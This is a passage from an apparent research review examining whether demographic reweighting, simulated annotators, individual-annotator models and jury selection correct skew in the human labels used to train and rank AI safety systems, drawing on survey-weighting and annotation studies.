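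Even this gain may come from identifying individual annotators. Zhang and Çöltekin held out texts rather than annotators for testing. By their counts, all but one of the 2,263 annotators in the hate-speech test also appeared in the training data, as did about two-thirds of those in the toxicity test. A profile with more attributes is more likely to be unique, so it can better identify a particular annotator. Scoring the remaining third of the toxicity annotators separately would show whether detailed profiles also help with annotators who weren't in the training data.

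Political ideology also complicates the comparison, because the census doesn't record it and it is closer to a measure of people's values than to a category such as age. If ideology accounted for most of the gain, the result would support asking annotators about their opinions more than counting them by demographic group.

Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025) found in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* that the benefit of profiles depends on the dataset. For each prediction, their model selects two or three of its specialized subnetworks based on the text and the annotator's identity and demographics. It did best where annotators disagreed a great deal and their attributes were related to their ratings. On chatbot safety conversations, where that relation was weak, a fine-tuned Llama model did better.

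The model's clearest success was on the largest dataset, toxicity ratings from about 17,000 annotators, where it had the lowest error of all the systems for every demographic group. Only about 40 percent of those annotators appeared in both the training and the test data, compared with 85 to 92 percent in the other four datasets. This result is therefore the most promising sign that profiles can help the model predict ratings from annotators it hasn't seen, given enough annotators to learn from. But the competing systems differed in more than their use of demographics, so the comparison can't show how much the profiles helped. The model also did badly when Wang and colleagues trained it on their three datasets, with a balanced accuracy on individuals of 0.505, almost the same as guessing.

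### Simulated annotators

If a model could predict how people from a missing group would label, a developcould simulate their labels instead of paying to recruit them. Xu and colleagues tried this for rare combinations of attributes. They report that a language model prompted with a profile agreed moderately well with human annotators, and that the best way to mix real and simulated labels varied by dataset.

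Other results are less encouraging. In the five tasks of Orlikowski and colleagues, adding a profile to the prompt of an 8-billion-parameter model that had not been fine-tuned clearly helped only on politeness, raising F1 by about 3 points. With a 70-billion-parameter model, profiles helped slightly on three tasks and hurt on two.

Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, measured how simulated people differ from the real people they represent. They took 14,000 respondents from the European Social Survey, 500 in each of 28 countries, and described each one to a language model by country, nine personal circumstances such as age and income, and answers to 21 questions about values. The model then answered 15 other survey questions, on subjects such as immigration, trust and religion, as if it were that person. The researchers used the same regression to predict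 the real and the simulated answers from the profiles.

| | Real people | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of each source's own variance that profiles explain | 19.2% | 69.5% | 73.1% |
| Total variance (real people = 1) | 1 | 0.872 | 0.615 |
| Variance that profiles leave unexplained, on the same scale | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |
| Correlation with the matched person's answers | | 0.28 | 0.26 |

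Profiles explained about 19 percent of the variance in people's answers, but about 70 percent in the simulated ones. Gemini's unexplained variance was only 32 percent of the human figure, and GPT-5-mini's was 18 percent, so simulated people with similar profiles resemble one another far too closely. Repeating the questions didn't solve the problem, since the differences between GPT-5-mini's repeated answers for the same profile amounted to only 12 percent of the unexplained variance in people's answers.

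The exact figures may not carry over to annotation because they come from survey opinions, not judgments of harmful content. The profiles also included values, which accounted for about a third of the predictable variation in people's answers and considerably more in the models' answers. Demographic attributes alone would have explained less than 19 percent of the variation in the real respondents' answers.

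If simulated annotators are similarly uniform, they would be least useful for finding minority objections. If 35 percent of a group would object to an item, the typical member would not, so a simulated group might contain almost no objectors. Under a rule that marks an item unsafe if at least 30 percent object, the simulated group would then let through an item that the real group would block.

Adding thousands more simulated annotators would make an estimate look more certain without making it more accurate, just as adding more people from a skewed pool would. Simulated labels would also mislead a developer trying to decide whether demographic categories matter, because opinions correlate with demographic profiles much more strongly in the models' output than among real people.

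Simulated answers may be more useful as a rough guide to a group's average. Suchecki and Florès estimated the expected answer for each profile, and the models' answers correlated with it at 0.59 and 0.55, compared with 0.44 for the real respondents' own answers. They also cite a study of the same survey in which adding the country's name raised the typical correlation between simulated and real national averages from about zero to 0.52. But the errors varied by model and question, so a developer would need real labels from the missing group to know how far to trust the simulated ones.

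## Tests of demographic reweighting in opinion surveys and training data

Annotation has no equivalent of an election result for checking weights, but opinion surveys can ask about things that governments also count, such as voting or vaccination. Many people who answer online surveys also volunteered for the work, as annotators do.

### Online polls and official figures

Mercer, Lau and Kennedy (2018), in *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?*, tested weights for the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization. They collected more than 30,000 interviews through three companies whose respondents sign themselves up. The questionnaire included 24 questions from high-quality federal surveys, on subjects from smoking to voting, so they could compare each weighted estimate with an official figure.

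The researchers drew samples of 2,000 to 8,000 people and weighted each by seven methods: raking, matching, propensity weighting and four combinations of these. Matching keeps the respondents who most resemble a model sample of the population and discards the rest. Propensity weighting estimates how likely each kind of person is to be in the survey and gives more weight to the unlikely ones. The researchers ran every method twice, first with age, sex, education, ethnicity and region, then with four political variables added: party, ideology, voter registration and whether the person was an evangelical Christian.

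| Average error, in percentage points | No weights | Demographic weights | Demographic and political weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 24 questions | 8.4 | 7.6 | 6.0 at best |
| Political engagement | 22.3 | 19.4 | 10.6 |
| Voted in 2014 | 32 | 29 | 17 |
| Voted in 2012 | 23 | 19 | 8 |

Demographic weights removed about a tenth of the average error, and even the best weights that included political variables removed less than a third. The choice of statistical method made little difference, since no method beat raking by more than 0.3 points. A larger sample didn't help either, as the average error with demographic raking was 7.7 points for both 2,000 and 8,000 people.

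The companies had already filled demographic quotas, so the weights had less imbalance to correct than they would in an ordinary annotator pool. The improvement from 8.4 to 7.6 points therefore understates what demographic balancing can do, but quotas and weights together still left 7.6 points of error.

The political variables helped most with voting because the samples overrepresented registered voters by 19 percentage points. Some of the remaining error may come from people who said they had voted when they hadn't, which weighting cannot correct.

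The weights that improved the voting estimates made the estimates about personal finances worse. The respondents were poorer than the public but better educated, and giving more weight to people with less schooling made the sample look poorer still. The two errors had partly offset each other, so correcting one exposed the other. Sarig and colleagues consider it an advantage of survey weights that one set serves every question. But a developer who uses one set for labels on profanity, violence and political insults risks improving some labels while making others worse.

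Weighting the whole sample also did little to improve estimates for small groups. Estimates for Hispanic respondents had the largest average error of any group, about 10 points after raking on both demographic and political variables. The most elaborate combination of methods reduced this error by less than a point.

The survey's opinion questions are closer to annotation, although they have no official answers. Adding political variables to the demographic ones lowered the share who said that Black people face a lot of discrimination from 58 to 55 percent, and the share who said the same of gay and lesbian people from 60 to 57 percent. Support for the Affordable Care Act, the health insurance law passed under President Obama, fell from 51 to 46 percent, while demographic weights alone had barely changed it. Mercer and colleagues think the political weights brought the partisan results closer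 to those of other polls, but they aren't certain that the new figures are more accurate. If views about discrimination affect what people call hateful, a pool of annotators with the right mix of ages and ethnic groups could still have a political skew.

### Vaccine surveys that stayed wrong after weighting

In 2021, three surveys regularly estimated how many American adults had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared these estimates with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) count of actual doses.

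| Survey | Typical number of respondents | Attributes used for weighting | Overestimate in mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | Age, gender, state and unspecified attributes of Facebook users | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 per wave | Age, sex, education, ethnicity, state, household size | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 per wave | Age, gender, ethnicity, education, region, city or country, income and, in about half the waves, party | 4 points |

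By the end of May, the Delphi–Facebook survey put the vaccinated share at 70 percent, while the CDC put it at 53 percent, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Vaccination surveys fell victim to big data paradox, Harvard researchers say* (2021).

The table shows the errors that remained after weighting. Weighting by education had already removed about 5 points of error from the Household Pulse, according to a rough estimate from its published figures. In late March, only 14 percent of its respondents had no more than a high-school education, compared with 39 percent of adults. The survey estimated that 39 percent of people in that group were vaccinated, rising to 67 percent among people with postgraduate degrees. Combining the rates for the four education levels gives about 52 percent vaccinated in the sample's original proportions and about 47 percent in the weighted proportions. The survey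 still overestimated vaccination in the states by 9 points that month, measured against the figures published at the time.

This should have been a favorable case for demographic weights, because the sample was badly out of balance and education was strongly related to the answer. Bradley and colleagues suggest that political party and living in a rural area may explain part of the remaining error. Neither of the two large surveys asked about party, and American census agencies aren't allowed to.

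To separate the effect of weighting from that of recruitment, the researchers reweighted one wave of Axios–Ipsos by age and gender only, much as Delphi–Facebook did. Its error grew by one point, to an overestimate of 2 points, while Delphi–Facebook's overestimate at the time was 11 points. The two surveys were still 9 points apart with nearly the same weights, so most of the difference must have another cause. The most likely cause is recruitment. Axios–Ipsos draws on a panel recruited by mail from a random sample of home addresses, and the company lends tablets and internet access to people who have neither. Question wording may also have contributed, because Axios–Ipsos asked whether people knew anyone who had received the vaccine and offered "I have" as an answer.

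A large sample didn't make up for poor recruitment. Using Meng's identity, Bradley and colleagues calculated that Delphi–Facebook's 250,000 weekly responses in April gave an estimate about as accurate as one from a simple random sample of fewer than 10 people. A smaller sample didn't guarantee accuracy either, since two of three other small or medium-sized online surveys they checked also missed the CDC figure.

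Neither study tested multilevel regression with post-stratification, which fits a separate model for each question. Mercer and colleagues note that it may be the best choice when one outcome matters most, as in an election. The best-known example with a very unrepresentative sample is *Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls* (2015), in which Wei Wang, David Rothschild, Sharad Goel and Andrew Gelman used answers from Xbox owners. Their model included party and past vote as well as demographic variables, so its success is not evidence that demographics alone would have been enough.

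These surveys may exaggerate the problem for annotation. On half of Pew's questions, the error was under 4 points before any weighting. Voting and vaccination both plausibly correlate with the public-spiritedness that leads people to answer surveys. Judgments of harm may be less related to a person's willingness to do annotation work, which would leave less error for weights to miss. The surveys can't settle this, but they show that a sample can match the census on several attributes and still be wrong by more than 10 points.

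### Duplicated labels in a simulated pool

With training data, weighted labels also have to change what a model learns. Eckman and colleagues tested whether PAIR, their method of duplicating labels, achieves this. They took 3,000 English tweets, each with 12 real labels for offensiveness and hate speech, and used them to simulate a population that was half type A and half type B. If a share p of the real annotators called a tweet offensive, type A people would do so with probability p − β and type B people with probability p + β, kept between 0 and 1. They varied β from 0.05 to 0.30, so the two types differed by 10 to 60 percentage points.

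They then generated labels for four training sets:

| Training set | Type A labels per tweet | Type B labels per tweet |
|---|---|---|
| Representative | 6 | 6 |
| Skewed | 6 | 3 |
| Skewed, with 12 labels | 9 | 3 |
| Adjusted with PAIR | 6 | 3, each included twice |

Type A supplies two-thirds of the labels in the skewed set of nine but makes up half of the population, so its post-stratification weight is 0.75 and type B's is 1.5. A dataset can't include a label one and a half times, so the researchers multiplied both weights by 4/3, which gives 1 and 2. They left the type A labels alone and added a copy of each type B label. Some weights need a larger multiplier. Weights of 1 and 1.4, for example, would both round to 1, removing the correction, unless the developer first multiplied them by 5 to get 5 and 7.

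The team trained RoBERTa on 2,000 of the tweets, tested it on another 500, and averaged the results of five training runs. They measured calibration as the average gap between the model's predicted probability and the share of annotators who had said yes, and accuracy as the F1 score of its yes/no predictions.

For offensive language, the calibration error of models trained on the skewed sets grew as β increased. The model trained on the adjusted set stayed close to the one trained on the representative set at every β. But F1 was about the same for all four models. The skewed set of nine lowers the rate of "offensive" labels by β/3, which is at most 10 points, so it changes the classification only of tweets near the dividing line. A developer who looked only at accuracy would probably conclude the skew was harmless. The lower probabilities would matter to anyone who blocks content above a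 fixed probability or wants to know how much of the public objects.

For hate speech, which made up only 17 percent of the labels, PAIR brought no clear gain on the full set of tweets. Oddly, the model trained on the representative set had the worst calibration for values of β between 0.10 and 0.20. Eckman and colleagues attribute the poor results to the rarity of hate speech and the design of the simulation. To see how the design could produce them, suppose that none of the real annotators called a tweet hateful and β is 0.2. Type A people's chance of flagging the tweet can't go below zero, so they never flag it, while type B people flag it 20 percent of the time. The simulated population would then flag it 10 percent of the time, and the skewed pool of nine about 7 percent. But the researchers measure calibration against the original share, which is zero, so the skewed pool looks better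 even though it is further from the population it is meant to represent.

The researchers also looked separately at tweets that 40 to 60 percent of the real annotators had said yes to, where the limits of 0 and 1 don't interfere. On these tweets, the adjusted and representative sets gave similar results for both kinds of label. For hate speech, they also seemed to do better than the skewed sets on both measures.

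So a correction made by duplicating labels can carry over to the trained model. The simulation can't test whether real demographic categories would supply the right correction, because the researchers designed its annotator types to do so. An annotator's type completely determines how they differ from other annotators, everyone's type is known, and the type B annotators in the pool judge exactly like type B people outside it, so there is no selection error in the survey statistics sense.

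Suppose a developer can't observe the types and weights by age instead. Half of the population is old, as are 60 percent of type B people and 40 percent of type A people. A pool of 600 type A and 300 type B annotators would then have 420 old people, or 47 percent. Weighting them up to 50 percent raises type B's share of the total weight from 33.3 to only 33.9 percent, when it should be 50. The pool would match the census on age, but about 96 percent of the skew would remain. Even if 90 percent of type B people and only 10 percent of type A people were old, weighting by age would leave almost 40 percent of the skew.

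Weighting by age works so poorly in this example because people join the pool according to their type, which age only weakly predicts. If the pool had too few type B annotators only because it had too few old people, weighting by age would remove the whole error, however weakly age and type were related. The success of weighting therefore depends on why the pool is out of balance, and comparing the pool with a census can't show that.

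The larger values of β also far exceed the demographic differences that researchers have found. The agreement figures of Wang and colleagues imply an 18-point gap, which corresponds to a β of 0.09. At that value, the skewed pool of nine would be off by 3 points.

### Training on a panel drawn by lot

Sana and colleagues used real annotators and real demographic attributes. They applied the same training method to different data from two schemes, the panel drawn to match American adults and the weighting of all annotators. The data consists of pairs of chatbot answers, each marked with the answer an annotator preferred. The method, direct preference optimization, makes a language model more likely to give the preferred answer and less likely to give the other. The researchers used it on Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters that had not yet been trained to follow instructions.

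They scored the results using a 75-clause constitution, a written set of principles for how an AI system should behave. In an earlier project, about 1,000 American adults, recruited to be broadly representative in age, gender, income and geography, had proposed and voted on the principles. GPT-5.2, a language model from OpenAI, wrote 40 questions for each clause, and the Llama models answered all 3,000. GPT-5.2 then ranked the answers to each question from best to worst five times, with the answers in a different random order each time.

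The scores below give the average number of the other four models that each one beat:

| Training data | Annotators | Pairs of answers | 1 billion | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel drawn by lot | 145 | 5,737 | 2.33 | 2.39 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's own American subset | 230 | 9,541 | 2.17 | 2.15 | 2.12 |
| All annotators, weighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.88 | 1.88 | 2.01 |
| All annotators, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.84 | 1.84 | 1.93 |
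| None | | | 1.78 | 1.74 | 1.49 |

At every model size, the panel's model did best, followed by the weighted model and then the unweighted one. The gain from weighting grew with model size, from 0.038 to 0.045 to 0.076. The panel's lead over the unweighted pool was much larger but didn't grow steadily, at 0.49, 0.56 and 0.53. At the largest size, the panel's model beat the unweighted model in 62 percent of head-to-head comparisons, and the weighted model beat the unweighted model in 52 percent.

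Sana and colleagues conclude that demographic representativeness brings a model closer to the values of a representative public, but a result they prove makes this hard to accept as an explanation for the panel's lead. The weighted objective equals the average objective over all the panels the lottery could have drawn. If matching American demographics caused the improvement, the weighted model should have gained about as much as a typical panel, but it gained only a seventh as much. Most of the panel's lead must therefore come from the particular 145 people drawn, or from training on a small dataset.

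Dataset size is a plausible explanation. The researchers trained every model for the same number of steps, so the unweighted model went through its data twice while the panel's model went through its much smaller set about 20 times. The panel's model had the fewest annotators and the most repetition, and it came first. The American subset's model had the second-fewest annotators and the second-most repetition, and it came second. When the researchers retrained these two models with fewer steps, so that their parameters changed about as much as those of the others, the order stayed the same and the gaps shrank slightly. But the panel's model still went through its data about 12 times.

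A panel of 145 annotators picked at random, without demographic quotas, would have provided the missing comparison. If it had done as well, the lottery's quotas would not explain the result. Several panels from the same lottery would also have helped, because one draw can't show how much the results depend on who is chosen. The paper's confidence intervals don't include this uncertainty, because they come from resampling the rankings and questions while holding the panel and the trained models fixed.

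The panelists' locations are another reason for doubt. Only 56 of the 145 lived in the United States, yet the panel's model beat the one trained on PRISM's American subset when judged against a constitution written by Americans. If matching the American public were decisive, the model trained on the American subset should have won. Country has large effects in several safety datasets, so the result is unlikely to mean that religion, marital status and the other quota attributes matter more than country.

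The problem of repetition does not affect the gain from weighting, because both models used the same 57,750 pairs. But before applying the demographic weights, the weighted scheme also gives each annotator the same total influence, regardless of how many pairs they supplied. The unweighted model appears to count every pair equally, which gives more influence to annotators who supplied more pairs. Some or all of the gain of 0.076 could therefore come from equalizing annotators' influence rather than from the demographic weights. Training a model with equal influence for each annotator but no demographic weights would separate the two effects.

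The scoring also makes the results less certain. GPT-5.2's five rankings of the same answers agreed well, but this shows only that it was consistent, and no people judged the answers. A model that writes clearer answers might rank higher on nearly every clause, whatever values it had learned. This is a particular concern here because models without earlier instruction training differ considerably in basic fluency.

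### Ranking chatbots by demographic group

Annotators also compare finished systems, and public leaderboards use their votes to rank chatbots. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) built HUMAINE, a leaderboard that adjusts for who votes. All three work for Prolific, the company that supplied the participants.

The researchers recruited 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom and divided them into 22 overlapping groups by country and then by age, ethnicity or political affiliation. Each participant chose a topic, sent every message to two anonymous chatbots at once, and then said which was better overall and on four specific qualities. Each group supplied between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, and the comparisons together covered 28 models.

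The statistical model gives each chatbot a general skill score and a separate adjustment for each group. The difference in total score between two chatbots determines the probability that a participant prefers one, prefers the other or declares a tie. The researchers estimate the adjustments by partial pooling. To rank the chatbots, they average each one's adjustments, weighted by each group's share of the population, and add the result to its general score. They describe these shares as census data, but the American census doesn't record political affiliation, so at least those figures must come from elsewhere.

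Rankings varied most by age. A chatbot's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first in the United States and second in the United Kingdom among people aged 18 to 34, but fifth in the United States and tenth in the United Kingdom among those aged 55 and over. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first overall, with a 96 percent probability of being the best.

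Ranks exaggerate these differences because many of the lower-ranked chatbots have nearly the same score, so a tiny change can move one several places. Chance alone would also make a group's ranking differ from the overall one. All the groups supplied similar numbers of comparisons, so chance probably doesn't explain why age matters about twice as much as ethnicity or politics. But it could account for a good part of the 1.3 and 1.5 places.

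The paper compares each group with the adjusted overall ranking but doesn't report how far the population weights moved that ranking. The movement for age was probably small. The group adjustments within each attribute average zero, so weighting changes a chatbot's score only if the groups have unequal population shares. Suppose that the young, middle and old age bands contain 28, 33 and 39 percent of adults, and that a chatbot scores 0.3 above its average with the young and 0.3 below with the old. The weighted adjustment is 0.28 × 0.3 − 0.39 × 0.3, or about −0.03, which is about a tenth of the adjustment for either group. A leaderboard whose voters were 80 percent young and 5 percent old would overstate the chatbot's population-weighted score by about 0.26.

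This is a reason to consider age when recruiting people to compare chatbots, and it goes against the general finding that demographic attributes hardly matter. But the result is about which chatbot people like and may not apply to what they consider harmful. Participants declared a tie 65 percent of the time on "Trust, Ethics & Safety", the quality closest to harm, compared with 10 percent when choosing an overall winner. Few conversations about cooking, sport or health give a chatbot a chance to behave dangerously. HUMAINE also has no groups for education or gender.

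### What each test could have detected

| Study | Standard of comparison | Result of demographic correction | Main obstacle to applying it to annotator skew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercer and colleagues | 24 official figures | Average error fell from 8.4 to 7.6 points | No official figures for opinions |
| Bradley and colleagues | Official count of vaccinations | The two large surveys remained 14 and 17 points too high | One behavior, closely tied to politics |
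| Eckman and colleagues | A simulated population | Calibration recovered for offensive language | Invented types replace demographic categories |
| Sana and colleagues | A publicly written constitution, with an AI judge | Weighted model beat unweighted model 52% of the time | Weighting also equalized annotators' influence |
| Petrova and colleagues | None outside the study | No comparison with an unadjusted ranking | Few judgments about harm |

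Only the surveys could have shown that a demographic correction leads to the wrong answer, because only they had a true population figure to compare it with. Petrova and colleagues' weighted ranking would have looked equally plausible if the participants had been quite unlike other people their age. The simulation could have shown that duplicated labels fail to change a model, and for hate speech it nearly did, but it couldn't have shown that a category was badly chosen. A poor result in the sortition experiment would have been as hard to interpret as the good one, because the small panel, the judge or the weights could have caused it.

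None of these studies compares reweighted annotator labels with labels from a probability sample, in which everyone in the population has a known chance of selection. They therefore provide no direct evidence on whether demographic weights bring safety labels closer to those the public would give.

Such a study wouldn't have to be enormous. It could compare 450 people from a probability sample with an annotator pool whose effective size is 450 after weighting. If people's general strictness has a standard deviation of 15 points, as in the earlier example, and each person labels many items, the difference between the two groups' average flagging rates would have a standard error of about 1 point, which is precise enough to detect a remaining bias of 3 points. Panels recruited by address, like the one behind Axios–Ipsos, could supply the probability sample. If both groups also reported their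 political affiliation, researchers could repeat Pew's comparison on real labels and see whether demographic attributes are enough.

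## Experiments in modeling individual annotators

A developer can also drop demographic categories and train an individual annotator model, which predicts how each person in the pool would label every item, including the many items that person never saw. These predictions describe the pool in far more detail than age or country does. But to correct for skew, the developer still has to decide how much each person should count.

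### How a model learns one person's judgments

Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, gave each annotator a separate output. Their model has an encoder, a language model shared by all annotators, which turns a text x into a list of 768 numbers, h(x). A small output layer, called a head, converts that list into one annotator's probable label. For yes/no labels, the head of annotator i amounts to

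P_i(x) = σ(w_i · h(x) + b_i)

where σ is the logistic function. The number b_i reflects how readily this person says yes in general, and the 768 numbers in w_i reflect which features of a text matter to them. A label from one annotator changes that person's head and the shared encoder, but nobody else's head. To reach a single verdict on a new text, the researchers compute a label from every head and take the majority.

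One experiment used 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. A pool of 18 annotators had labeled the posts for hate speech, with about three labels per post.

| Model | F1 on the majority verdict | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| One output, trained on majority verdicts | 57.3 | 20.5 minutes |
| A separate model for each annotator | 53.5 | 158.4 minutes |
| Shared encoder, one head per annotator | 59.5 | 22.3 minutes |

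Davani and colleagues suggest that majority verdicts are inconsistent training data. Two posts can contain the same slur and get opposite verdicts because different people happened to see them. A model with a separate head for each annotator predicts all 18 annotators' verdicts on every post, so the mix of annotators no longer varies by chance from post to post, though it is still the mix of the original pool.

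The heads also give an estimate of how much people would disagree about a post, and this estimate tracked actual disagreement better than two standard measures of a model's uncertainty. But a developer doesn't need individual heads for this, because a model trained directly to predict disagreement did about as well. The heads' predictions also sometimes differ on posts that annotators agreed about. Every annotator who saw a post declaring it OK to be a Nazi labeled it hateful, but only 8 of the 18 heads classified it that way.

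Other models replace the head with a learned vector for each annotator. The model combines this vector with the numbers for the text and passes both to a shared output layer. Training adjusts the vector to help predict that person's labels, so people who label alike tend to get similar vectors. Zhang and Çöltekin describe a model of this kind by Mokhberian and colleagues (2024), and Orlikowski and colleagues cite another by Deng and colleagues (2023). A vector can be much shorter than the 769 numbers in a head, so it can be learned from fewer labels.

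The newest method puts some of an annotator's earlier labels in a large language model's prompt, and the model predicts their next label. The model itself stores nothing about the annotator.

### Performance in a recent competition

Learning with Disagreements is a recurring competition in which teams predict labels that people disagree about. In the 2023 edition, the model described in *iLab at SemEval-2023 Task 11 Le-Wi-Di* (2023) predicted each annotator's labels separately and did not beat an ordinary single-output model. But that edition scored how well a system captured the overall level of disagreement, not how well it predicted each person's labels.

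In *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025) report on the next edition, which scored both and had fifteen participating teams. Annotators of the four datasets judged irony, sarcasm, whether two questions mean the same thing, and whether one sentence follows from another, so none of the datasets is about harm.

*Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (Sorensen and Choi, 2025) describes the winning system. It puts an average of between 16 and 35 of an annotator's past labels into the prompt of Gemma 3, a 12-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned on prompts of the same form. Sorensen and Choi then removed one component at a time to measure its contribution. For irony and inference, the errors below are the share of wrong labels. For the other two, they are the average distance from the true rating, as a fraction of the scale.

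| | Irony | Sarcasm | Same meaning | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 506 | 872 | 4 | 4 |
| Training labels per annotator | 120 | 29 | 400 | 361 |
| Error: always the most common label | 0.316 | 0.239 | 0.362 | 0.345 |
| Error: best system for the dataset | 0.289 | 0.156 | 0.080 | 0.124 |
| Error: Sorensen and Choi | 0.289 | 0.156 | 0.119 | 0.270 |
| The same with only one past label | 0.305 | 0.185 | 0.216 | 0.321 |
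| The same without demographics | 0.295 | 0.156 | 0.122 | 0.268 |

Past labels helped much more than demographic profiles. The profiles made a statistically detectable difference only on irony, and that difference was small. But the sarcasm profiles contained only age and gender, so that dataset was a weak test of demographics.

On irony, no other system did significantly better than calling every reply "not ironic". Leonardelli and colleagues suspect that the dataset has too many annotators. That explanation seems doubtful, because the sarcasm data has more annotators, with fewer labels each, and the systems improved on its baseline far more. The rating scale may be a better explanation. People differ in how they use the sarcasm data's six-point scale, and two dozen examples can show that someone hardly ever goes above 2. A yes/no label reveals less about the annotator. Many safety datasets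 use yes/no labels, so the irony result may be the better guide to how well models of individual annotators would work on them.

The large improvements in the last two columns are less relevant to ordinary annotation. Each of those datasets has four annotators who labeled everything and wrote an explanation for every label, and the leading systems used the explanations.

Adding up predictions for individual annotators can also show how the whole pool divides. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (2025), which describes the runner-up, does this after predicting each annotator's labels from ten past ones. The winner also added up its predictions. On irony, its estimate of the share who would say "ironic" was off by 21 percentage points on average, compared with 26 for the baseline. Much of that error was unavoidable because each item has only about five labels. If 30 percent of all people would find a reply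 ironic, a forecast of exactly 30 percent would still miss the share among five random annotators by 17 points on average.

### Labels per annotator

How many labels a model needs from each person depends on what it has to learn. Suppose strict annotators flag 70 percent of borderline items and lenient ones flag 30 percent. A developer who sorts people by whether they flag more or less than half of these items will misclassify 16 percent of them with five labels each, but only about 3 percent with 20. A model needs many more labels to learn a person's views on a particular subject. If one post in twenty insults a religion, 20 labels will include about one such post.

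Davani and colleagues ran into this problem with GoEmotions, a dataset of Reddit comments labeled for emotions. Its 82 annotators labeled about 2,400 comments each on average, but 29 of them labeled fewer than 1,000 and six fewer than 100. Annotators marked only 1.6 percent of comments as expressing fear, so someone who labeled 100 comments would have marked fear once or twice. Some heads had no positive example to learn from. Individual heads beat the majority-vote model on only two of six emotions. After the researchers dropped the 29 least active annotators, the heads did better on four of the six, although most of the differences were within the variation between training runs.

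Excluding annotators who have too few labels to model can add to the skew. Those who leave after a few hundred labels may be the ones who find the material most upsetting. If they are also the strictest, excluding them makes the remaining pool more lenient.

On a fixed budget, collecting more labels from each annotator means hiring fewer annotators. Suppose a developer can pay for 10,000 labels, and people's general flagging rates have a standard deviation of 15 points, as in earlier examples. Ten randomly chosen annotators with 1,000 labels each would be ideal for training individual heads, but their average flagging rate would estimate the population's with a standard error of about 5 points. With 500 annotators and 20 labels each, the standard error would be under 1 point, but 20 labels are too few to train an individual head, as Zhang and Çöltekin found.

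Predicting new annotators' labels is also difficult. Orlikowski and colleagues found that identifiers work better than profiles for known annotators but fail for new ones. Consistent with this, they report that the vectors of Deng and colleagues predicted new annotators' labels no better than the text alone did. The 2025 competition didn't test predictions for new annotators, because everyone in its test data had also supplied training data.

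Putting an annotator's past labels in the prompt may solve part of the problem. Sorensen and Choi also tested a 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma without fine-tuning, so its only information about each annotator came from the prompt. Its error on sarcasm was 0.176, well below the baseline's 0.239, but its error on irony was 0.312, about the same as the baseline's. Such a system might therefore predict a new annotator's sarcasm ratings from about 29 labels without retraining. It would still have no labels from people who never join the pool, and a correction for skew has to represent them.

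### Why accurate predictions leave the skew in place

Suppose the pool is 30 percent strict and 70 percent lenient, with flagging rates of 0.7 and 0.3 as before. The population is half strict and half lenient, and strictness is unrelated to age in both the pool and the population.

The pool's average flagging rate is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, while the target is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.50. Weighting by age does not change this average, because every age group in the pool is 30 percent strict and so has the same flagging rate of 0.42.

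With enough labels, a model of individual annotators can detect a difference that age doesn't capture: some annotators flag at a rate of about 0.7 and others at about 0.3. But if the developer averages the model's predictions over everyone in the pool, the result is again 0.42, even if every prediction is perfect. To get 0.50, the developer has to give strict annotators a weight of 0.5/0.3, or 1.67, and lenient ones 0.5/0.7, or 0.71. Those weights assume that half the population is strict, which the developer can't learn from the labels or look up in a census, because no census measures strictness.

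Choosing weights by accuracy can make the problem worse. Davani and colleagues mention using only the best-performing heads for the final prediction, but they warn against weighting annotators just to predict the majority verdict more accurately. Such weighting would reduce the influence of heads that often disagree with the majority, which is lenient here. If the developer dropped all the strict annotators, the flagging rate would fall from 0.42 to 0.30.

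The share of strict people in the population has to be estimated from data outside the annotator pool. Surveys of values may provide an approximate figure if strictness follows from the values they measure. Alternatively, a developer could pay a random sample of the population to label a short test set. With 400 people labeling 20 items each, the estimated share of strict people would have a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, and the corrected flagging rate would have an error of about 1 point. Those 8,000 labels would be too few to replace a large training set, but enough to set weights for it. This weighting works only if strict annotators in the pool judge items the way strict people outside it do. Demographic weighting makes the same assumption about age groups.

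### Choosing a jury

*Jury Learning* (Gordon et al., 2022) makes the choice of weights explicit. Its system models each annotator in a dataset, using the text and the person's identifier and demographic attributes. The developer then specifies a jury by reserving seats for people with certain characteristics. For each new item, the system draws annotators at random to fill the seats, predicts how each would judge the item, and averages the predictions. It repeats the draw many times and reports the median of these averages.

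A developer can thus reintroduce demographic categories at the last step, when choosing the jury. If half of the seats go to young people and half to old people, the average jury gives each age group half of the influence, as post-stratification does, and the selection error remains. In the strict-and-lenient example, a jury balanced by age would still flag at 0.42. The developer could instead reserve half of the seats for strict annotators, but would first have to know that half is the right share.

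The procedure does have advantages over weighting. An item may have only three or four real labels, with none from a particular group, but the model can predict how every annotator in that group would label it. The developer can also change the jury without retraining. For example, Muslim annotators could fill half of the seats for posts about Muslims, which isn't possible with a single set of census weights. And if the developer decides that a minority's view should count for more than its population share, that decision is visible in the number of seats.

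However, repeated draws may give a false impression of precision. If the pool has three Muslim annotators, the Muslim jurors always come from those three, so a thousand juries provide no more information about Muslims than those three people do.

### Clusters of annotators

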